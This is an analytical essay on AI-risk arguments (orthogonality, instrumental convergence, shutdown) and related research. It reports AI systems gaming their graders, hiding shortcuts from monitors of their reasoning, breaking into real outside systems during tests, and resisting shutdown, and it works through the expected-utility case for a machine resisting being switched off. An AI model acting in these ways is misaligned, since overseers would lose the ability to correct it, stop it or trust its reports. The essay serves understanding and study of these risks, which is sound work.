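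Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how often programs cheat. They think the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. They report that the researchers working on program repair eventually closed every loophole by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions. Chivers leaves this out of his newspaper version. He would presumably answer, in the words of his seventh chapter's title, that with a superintelligence "you have to get it right first time".

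Some of the repairs took several attempts. A group of physicists wanted to find very low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point in space. They corrected their model, the program broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms cope with high rates of mutation, wanted to remove any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent, so he measured each one in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing when they met them. He changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment, but the organisms then sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so many still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction along each line of descent as it happened. Ofria's case is a better warning than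 the noughts and crosses, because he saw the problem, tried to stop it, and for a while selected for organisms that passed his test.

### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Readers of the broom and paperclip examples may wonder why such a clever machine wouldn't see what its makers had meant, a question the Irish Times article left open. Chivers told Leslie that people often ask this, and answered that the AI "doesn't care what you want" but cares about whatever maximises the number in its brain.

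In the expected-utility formula, a more intelligent broom is better at estimating $P(o \mid a)$, the probability of each outcome given an action. It would know that the flood will horrify Mickey, and could even predict when he'll come back with the axe. But neither affects $U$, which is still 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Whether a very intelligent machine would come to revise $U$ is a separate question.

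Chivers supports his answer with evolution, which favours people who pass on as many genes as they can, but did so by making sex and sweet food pleasant. People now understand what those pleasures are for, yet this hasn't made them want as many children as possible. Soares used birth control to make the same point in the Nautilus interview. The evolution example is the best reply to the objection that general readers are likely to meet, because it describes their own behaviour.

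An obvious objection is that if the machine understands what Mickey wants, he could just tell it to do that. The goal could refer to the machine's own understanding of his wishes instead of a list he has to write out. Soares had considered something like this, and the hand-written score for the broom was only a simplification. In a note to his 2017 talk, he observed that nobody can write down by hand what a cat looks like, but a learning system can pick it up from examples. He thought it plausible that a system could learn the concept of "value" too.

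Learning the concept still wouldn't be enough, because the machine also has to act on it. Soares told Nautilus that there were two problems, finding a good direction for a very capable system and knowing how to point the system that way. He thought the second was more important, and said that Mickey had successfully "aimed" his broom. The cartoon therefore leaves out the problem its main promoter considered worse, because the broom pursues exactly the goal Mickey wrote. Engineers who train an AI by rewarding behaviour that looks good can't be sure it has learned the goal they intended, since a different goal may have earned the same rewards. Chivers's comparison with evolution illustrates this problem, but he presents it as though it illustrated the same thing as the broom.

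### What language models have changed

For everyday requests, the broom that follows instructions literally is now a poor guide to how AI fails, though Chivers's readers in 2019 had little reason to expect this change. A language model told to fill a cauldron will respond on the assumption that the person wants a dry floor, and it may reply with a question if anything is unclear. Nobody had to write a penalty for floods, because the model learned about floors and what annoys people from an enormous amount of human writing.

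Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure it is trained or tested on without doing the intended task, has persisted. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, largely about o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. In METR's tests on AI research tasks, o3 hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30%. On a broader set of software tasks it did so in 8 of 1,087, under 1%. One likely reason for the gap is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one research task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed and submitted that instead. This resembles the case of the deleted files more than that of the empty list.

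METR also asked o3 whether such behaviour was what the user had intended, and it said no all ten times. This comes close to a direct test of Chivers's reply to Leslie, because the model could tell what people wanted and did something else. The result has limits, since a system can answer such a question correctly without having considered it during the task. But it does rule out the explanation that o3 had misunderstood the task.

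Developers have tried to train the habit away, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes one attempt that went wrong. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Much the same had happened with Ofria's organisms. The penalty fell on what the researchers could see, so training favoured shortcuts they couldn't see. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

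The closest real event so far to Mickey's flooded workshop came in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic examined the incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

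Much of this fits the cartoon. People gave an instruction that was reasonable for the situation they had in mind, and the machines kept following it when the situation was different. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so they don't resemble Skynet either. But the company blamed the models as well as the set-up, judging their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mickey's broom has no such evidence, or at least nothing in its program that would make the evidence matter. Claude could have worked out that its testers didn't want it to attack strangers' computers, and a careful human tester who saw the same signs would have stopped to check. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also got into real companies' systems during tests, so the problem isn't limited to one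 company's training.

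## The clever machine with a stupid goal

However clever Mickey's broom became, it would keep fetching water as long as its utility function stayed the same. Many readers find this hard to accept because they expect a machine that can outthink humanity to notice eventually that filling a cauldron isn't worth the trouble. Chivers answers them in the title of his ninth chapter, "You can be intelligent, and still want to do stupid things" (as listed by Barnes & Noble). The idea comes from Bostrom, who named it the orthogonality thesis.

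### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claimed that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He called this the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal means at right angles, and he pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis, final goals on the other, and a possible agent at nearly every point.

Chivers's argument depends largely on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. This skill is equally useful for any goal, just as a road atlas is equally useful to a doctor and a burglar.

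Bostrom qualifies the thesis with "more or less" and "in principle". "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay clever for long. "In principle" is the bigger concession, because Bostrom limits the thesis in a footnote to what is logically possible. Engineers who knew how to build the intelligence might still find it very hard to give the machine the goal they wanted.

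His first reason for believing the thesis is that people have met only one kind of highly intelligent creature. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but their brains were almost the same. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its young, because evolution would have shaped it too. An AI needn't care about any of these, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This is a good reason not to generalise from people, but it doesn't show that such an AI could exist.

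Yudkowsky and Soares have a more direct argument in *Orthogonality*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family will work out how to make a great many of them, and won't give up because cubes are boring. So a mind can be very good at making cubes without valuing them for their own sake. A machine that did the same calculations and took whichever action led to the most cubes would be just as good at the job, and would have no reason to do anything else. It could also get full marks in an ethics exam and still make cubes, because knowing the answers wouldn't affect which action it took.

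The argument is persuasive about cubes, but it assumes that one can separate planning from the wants a person had while learning to plan. Some critics deny that this is possible for intelligence in general.

### Possible, unrelated or likely

Chivers uses "can" in his chapter title, so he claims only that the combination is possible. In an early description of the book, his literary agency similarly wrote that an AI might be exceptionally intelligent and "value almost anything". But in a later interview, Chivers explained the thesis as the idea that the goals people give an AI "are not related to its level of intelligence", which, taken literally, is a different and stronger claim.

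Popular accounts tend to treat three different claims as one. Let $i$ be an agent's intelligence, $g$ its final goal, and $D$ the set of goals that would be disastrous for people.

- Possibility: for nearly every pair of $i$ and $g$, an agent with that pair could exist.
- Independence: knowing how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing about its goal, so $P(g \mid i) = P(g)$.
- Likelihood: the AIs that people actually build have a substantial chance of being both very intelligent and dangerous, so $P(g \in D \mid i \text{ is high})$ is large enough to worry about.

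Bostrom's thesis is the possibility claim, which implies neither of the other two. Intelligence and goals could also be unrelated without AI being dangerous. If developers managed to give kind goals to every system they built, stupid or clever, goals wouldn't depend on intelligence and everyone would be safe.

People who argue from independence to danger usually assume that an AI's goal is something like a random draw. If only 100 of a million possible goals are safe, a random draw is safe once in 10,000 times. But a developer who aims for a safe goal and succeeds 99 times in 100 faces a 1% risk. That risk depends on the developer's success rate, so it would be the same if there were a billion bad goals instead of a million.

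Others besides newspaper readers share this confusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about what is possible. Both samples are tiny, and an early comment on the second poll may have revealed the answer. The essay attributes the confusion partly to the name, since many people who use statistics take "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. It also notes that Bostrom thought an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values, which is a claim about likelihood that his thesis doesn't support.

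In the interview, Chivers immediately added that you can give a highly intelligent AI a stupid task, so he may have meant only that this is possible. His chapter title is the better summary.

The case for worrying about AI needs a claim about how likely AIs are to be dangerous. Caplan made this point to Yudkowsky in 2016, when he proposed replacing the premise "AIs are not automatically nice" with one that they have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Yudkowsky, replying in the comments about a different premise, agreed that only probabilities matter. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the orthogonality thesis a similarly modest role, which is to show that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it will care about human welfare. The argument for catastrophe also requires that agents with most goals would seek power, that developers would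 struggle to remove this tendency before releasing them, and that the results would be terrible.

Chivers has other arguments that AI is dangerous, including the broom and the programs that cheated. He uses the ninth chapter to stop readers from assuming that intelligence will solve the problem by itself.

### A mind wise enough to see what is good

The oldest objection is that a sufficiently wise mind would see what is good and do it. On this view, a superintelligence would discover that paperclips are worthless the same way it would discover new theorems.

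In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argues that three things would have to be true for this to happen. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them must be moved to act on them (moral internalism). He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and thinks that if it held, most of his defence of the thesis would fail.

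Two of the conditions have a fair amount of expert support. The philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both:

$$0.65 \times 0.41 \approx 0.27$$

The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. It would be hard to call the objection silly, though a poll of philosophers doesn't measure the probability that it is right.

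Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that the objection misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and never feel any urge to follow it. They say that such a professor isn't really judging anything to be wrong, and is only using the words. They could say the same of a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, so internalism needn't rule out such a machine.

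Bostrom's own reply is that he means intelligence, not full rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, and people are worried about brilliant planners with mad goals.

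Another weakness of the objection is that the true morality might not favour us. Bostrom considered this in *Superintelligence*. If pleasure were the only good, a perfectly moral machine would have reason to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggested compromise, in which the machine gets almost the entire accessible universe and people keep the Milky Way.

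### Two senses of "intelligence"

Bostrom defends his thesis by defining intelligence narrowly, but the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this creates a problem for the wider argument about AI risk. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reduces the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, the kind people have. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal without questioning it. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

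Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. To realise these things, it must think about more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point is for both of them to enjoy it.

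Häggström replies that the program could have the thought but needn't accept it. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Whether a clever program would accept that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, depends on what "utility" means. If it means the program's own utility, which counts only games won, the statement is false and the program will reject it. If it means something else, such as obedience to the Ten Commandments, the program can agree that killing everyone would break them and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

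This answers the charge that the argument is inconsistent. Skill at reaching goals can include a complete understanding of ethics, so "intelligence" can mean the same thing in both premises. But this reply doesn't settle whether such a program would keep its goal. Häggström admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

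Some evidence also supports Müller and Cannon, since people do reconsider their deepest aims and sometimes change them. Dung's first answer is that people's real final goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises, but hunger strikers make this hard to believe. His second, better answer is that people and AI systems are very different, and goals might be separable from reasoning in machines even if they aren't in us.

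Even if Müller and Cannon are entirely right, their argument offers limited comfort, because they accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, perhaps enough to be a catastrophic risk.

### Where a machine's goals come from

Other critics argue from how minds actually develop rather than from what is logically possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suspects that learning to respond to moral features of the world and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a system that became superintelligent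 would probably have acquired moral abilities in the process.

Dung's counter-evidence is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score. Developers can train a system to do very well on nearly any score, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points and ignoring the game. Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary score could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Training on pointless scores has so far produced narrow skills, so the critics may be right about general ones.

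The most practical objection is that developers choose what to train for. Hardly any of them want to wipe out the world, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that this could outweigh the difficulty of making AI safe, even if that difficulty is very great. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the orthogonality thesis has no bearing on how easy it is to instil a particular goal. They think the evidence on that question is discouraging, because they expect current training methods to produce complex, weird and unintended preferences. Researchers have started to test how training affects a model's values.

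### What language models seem to value

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions, then gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a spread $s$ to fit the choices. The chance that a model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

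$$P_{1,2} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If a model chose at random, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities would fit its choices well. The fit improved as models became more capable, and the largest models showed such circular preferences less than 1% of the time.

The more capable models also had more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train them on much the same text. Whatever the cause, this is evidence against the idea that capability and values are independent, since you could partly predict what one of these models preferred from how capable it was. But it gives little support to the idea that intelligence brings wisdom, because the models could have learned their shared values from that text.

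Some of the preferences the models shared were reassuring. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion. Other preferences were ugly. By the researchers' calculations, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted it to have either preference.

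It isn't clear how much these preferences affect behaviour. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and GPT-4o may deny ranking nationalities if asked directly. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the largest models picked their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. That is far more often than chance would produce, but far less often than a machine that always maximises a number would pick it.

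### Bad advice about cars

In a second group of experiments, researchers change a model's values and observe the effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding that started this work. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took a language model that had already been through safety training and trained it further on insecure computer code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to code, such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

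It isn't peculiar to code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several fields, such as car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates for three models, each of which had extra training in one field. The test used 168 prompts from outside that field, with eight answers to each:

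| Field of the extra training | Misaligned answers out of 1,344 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3% |

Extra training on bad car advice is unlikely to make a model much cleverer or more stupid, but it can change how the model treats people. This is about as close as an experiment on today's systems can get to showing that similar abilities can go with different values. It also shows that developers can't necessarily adjust one value at a time. Someone who trained a model to be careless about brakes would also make it worse in other ways, which is a problem for anyone relying on developers to give models the values they intend.

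These rates don't measure how likely an accident is, because the researchers set out to produce the effect. Zhang and colleagues came closer to simulating an accident when they trained on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted ones, which a developer might well have regarded as good training data, caused some. The OpenAI researchers found natural human data less harmful. It caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

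What a model learned before the extra training also affects how it behaves afterwards. Zhang and colleagues looked at models' internal activity as the models read each test question, before any of the bad training. From this they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well the models would behave on those questions after it. So a model's values depend on an enormous amount of human writing and then on everything developers do to the model, including things whose effects nobody intended. This makes its values different from a random draw from all possible goals.

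*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, and its severity tended to increase with model size (a correlation of 0.67). This is more evidence against independence, but this time it goes against the expectation that bigger models behave better. The sample is small, though.

The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. In the OpenAI experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Both results are evidence against the idea that a mistake in training must lead to dangerous values. But a developer has to know that there is something to fix, and one who checked only how well the model was learning its task could easily train it past the point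 where it was safe to stop.

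## The chess machine that will not be switched off

If training leaves a machine with the wrong goal, its makers might hope to switch it off and try again. Chivers explains why that could be difficult by describing an AI that only wants to win at chess. He writes in The Irish Times that the AI will win more games if it is still plugged in and fewer if someone reprograms it to care about Monopoly, and that it will play better with more computing power. It therefore has reason to stop people from unplugging or reprogramming it and to acquire more computers, even though it doesn't fear death.

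Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. If the claim is false, people can probably correct a badly chosen goal once they notice it, but if it is true, the machine has a reason to stop them.

### Where the chess machine came from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a chess robot to make this argument a decade before Chivers. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, protect themselves and try to acquire resources. He presented the paper in Memphis that March, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. An earlier speaker on the ethics of military robots had suggested that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. In the transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk*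 (2009), he warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would be harmful too. It would resist its owners' attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

The Monopoly example also has a forerunner in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), published on Omohundro's website. There, someone tries to make the chess robot play draughts too, and it resists because it would then play less chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the off-switch argument and explain it to friends, while adults in his audiences had stood up red-faced to object.

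Bostrom took up the idea in the 2012 paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis. He argued that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed five, and all of them apply to the chess machine:

| Bostrom's convergent goal | Why the chess machine would want it |
| --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | It wins no more games once someone unplugs it |
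| Goal preservation | If it cared about Monopoly, it would stop trying to win at chess |
| Cognitive enhancement | It would choose better moves |
| Better technology | Faster chips would let it examine more positions in the same time |
| Resources | More computers and energy would let it think harder and play more games |

Chivers combines the last three as computing power, which is sensible in a short article. He also introduces the whole list with "whatever the AI's goal is", which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's "wide range". It is easy to think of exceptions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and which would be delayed if it acquired advanced technology first.

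### An example with numbers

Suppose the chess machine plays ten games a day and wins nine, and its utility function counts the games it wins. Its operators plan to switch it off tonight. Otherwise it would run for another 99 days. It can play as usual today, or give up today's games to try to disable the switch, with a 20% chance of success.

$$E(\text{allow}) = 9$$

$$E(\text{resist}) = 0.2 \times 99 \times 9 = 178.2$$

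The machine resists even though it will probably fail. It would resist with any chance of success above about 1%, because it is risking nine wins to gain 891.

The answer changes if the machine is different in certain ways:

| Version of the machine | Expected wins if it allows shutdown | Expected wins if it resists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 9 | 178.2 |
| It counts only today's games | 9 | 0 |
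| It has no way of affecting the switch | 9 | 0 |
| It counts wins by any machine, and a successor that wins 9.5 games a day will replace it | 949.5 | 930.6 |

So the machine will resist being switched off only if its goal covers future games and it can do something about the switch. The last row shows that the goal also has to be its own wins, or that the machine must at least expect nobody to win as many games without it. A machine whose goal was only for somebody to win a lot of chess games would let a better player replace it.

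The machine must also plan ahead using a picture of the world that includes the switch. Ordinary chess programs search only through possible moves on a board, which don't include disabling a switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post on a Utrecht University website, takes Omohundro to be describing existing AIs. That would have been a poor description of the chess programs of the time. Omohundro did limit his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, but he encouraged the misreading by adding that this included every system discussed at the conference.

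An obvious remedy is to give the machine a bonus of $B$ wins if it is switched off. Allowing shutdown is then worth $9 + B$, and resisting is worth $178.2 + 0.8B$, since the machine still gets the bonus if it fails. It stops resisting once $B$ is above 846. But once $B$ is above 891, being off is worth more to the machine than playing for the remaining 99 days, so it has a reason to get itself switched off when nobody had planned to. The programmers have to set $B$ between these two figures, which both depend on the machine's own estimates. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved more generally that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try either to prevent or to cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

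In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) considers what an agent prefers after someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he asks. An AI could in principle also prefer to carry on only until it is asked to stop, but Chivers's machine can't, because its utility function contains only chess.

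### Monopoly and the Sirens

Chivers sums up the case for goal preservation in the title of his eleventh chapter: a machine won't win more chess games if it stops caring about chess. The machine evaluates any proposed change with the utility function it has now. After reprogramming, it might play Monopoly brilliantly and score very highly by its new standard, but those victories are worth nothing by its present one, so in the example above reprogramming is exactly as bad as shutdown.

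Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that took up a lot of memory and that it never expected to need. It might adopt a taste for revenge and tell its rivals about it to deter them. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to care about a marketer's products. In each case the change serves the goals the agent already had, so these exceptions are little help to an engineer who wants to replace a bad goal with a good one.

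Chivers illustrates goal preservation with Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to Peter McCluskey's *Book review*, Chivers claims that the Sirens would rewrite Odysseus's utility function. McCluskey doubts that anyone could verify this, since the Sirens might merely persuade Odysseus to make false predictions about his expected utility.

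In the expected-utility formula, the Sirens could change either $U$ or $P$. Suppose Odysseus rates getting home at 100 and shipwreck at 0. If the song makes him rate shipwreck at 200, it has changed $U$, which represents what he wants. If it convinces him that he can visit the island and still get home, it has changed $P$, and he wants what he always wanted but is mistaken about how to get it. His crew would see him struggling against the ropes in both cases. Homer's version favours McCluskey, because the Sirens promise that a man who stops to listen will sail on happier and wiser. That prediction is false, and Odysseus could believe it without any change in his values.

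The chess machine has every reason to accept corrections to its predictions, such as evidence that its usual opening loses, because better predictions win more games. It has reason to resist only changes to its final goal. Engineers could therefore expect a machine to cooperate when they fix its factual mistakes but not when they fix its values. A story that treats both kinds of correction alike makes the machine seem more resistant to correction than the argument implies.

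McCluskey thinks the chapter title explains well why a simple AI would keep caring about its most fundamental goals, but he asks whether the same is true of an AI with more complex, human-like goals. A person who gives up chess for Monopoly may have wanted company all along, and so has changed only a subgoal. Today's language models also have a jumble of learned preferences and follow them inconsistently, so it is hard to say which preference, if any, they would protect as their goal.

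Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Even if they are right, an engineer could build a machine that compares futures by counting chess wins, and it would rank the Monopoly future last.

### Counting goals

The chess machine shows that one goal can give a machine a reason to stay on. Instrumental convergence is a claim about a great many goals, so testing it requires a way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) supplied one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a list of states, actions that move an agent between the states, and a reward for being in each state. They kept the states and actions fixed and shuffled the rewards among the states.

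A tiny example gives the idea. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three places: a library, a garden or the "off" state. There are six ways to hand out rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among them, and "off" gets the highest reward in only two. With $N$ places to settle and $N$ different rewards, the share of arrangements in which the agent does best by avoiding shutdown is

$$\frac{N-1}{N}$$

With 100 places the share is 99%. The agent doesn't need to value its life. "Off" is one place, and there are many others.

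Turner and colleagues proved a more general result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If the agent can never leave the "off" state but could settle in a different one, at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour avoiding shutdown as accepting it. In their Pac-Man example, a move that leads straight to a ghost ends the game in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most are nothing like the game's real scoring.

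They also defined power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state $s$,

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a randomly drawn reward function, $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control where it starts. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. Having more options gives the agent more power, so a state from which it can stay put or move permanently to one neighbour has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

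The theorems apply to agents that always act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, which no real system does. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and said they didn't yet formally understand when seeking power would mean disempowering anyone. They also acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Because nobody chooses an AI's goal at random, counting possible goals is a limited guide to real machines.

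Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the result depends on how one sets out the agent's possible states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If 98 of the 100 places in the example above were in Dreamland, the highest reward would be there in 98% of the arrangements, and most agents would go in and stay there harmlessly. One might object that a sensible agent would see all those states as practically the same, but that would make the number of states a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original argument depended on that number.

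Thorstad's other main complaint is that Bostrom concludes too quickly that agents would pursue whatever would be useful to them. More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The chess machine lacks these other concerns only because Chivers gave it a single goal.

Gallow grants Bostrom more than Thorstad does. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random draw, and asks what she would probably do. He finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

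His case for goal preservation is the most favourable to Chivers. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes $a$ and $b$. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever she now prefers. If she changes them, she will certainly pick $a$. Gallow lets her care about the change itself, so that getting $a$ with new desires has a value of its own. She changes her desires only if this value beats both of the others. If all three values come from the same random distribution, then

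$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{2}{3}$$

That is a real tendency, but a modest one for an argument about the end of the world.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that a preference for more choices need not be a preference for survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. All else equal, a Sia who picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play, because far more of the possible plans begin with playing. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

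None of this refutes the chess example, since the machine's goal isn't drawn at random. The goal continues indefinitely and nothing else in the machine's utility function limits it, and for such a goal the calculation about the switch is correct. The critics have shown that Chivers can't extend the result to "whatever the AI's goal is" just by pointing out that many goals exist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but says the idea may be of little use for prediction when one knows nothing about an agent's final goals. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the kind Chivers worries about.

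### Language models and the off switch

In 2019 this was a thought experiment. Language models can now work as agents that read about their own shutdown and act on what they read, so researchers have begun to test them.

The closest match to the chess machine is an experiment at Palisade Research, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

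The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when told to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

One explanation is that the models didn't know which instruction mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested this for Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found it trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It often suspected that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied perfectly when told to shut down after finishing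 the problems, although a strong general wish to survive should have made them resist then too.

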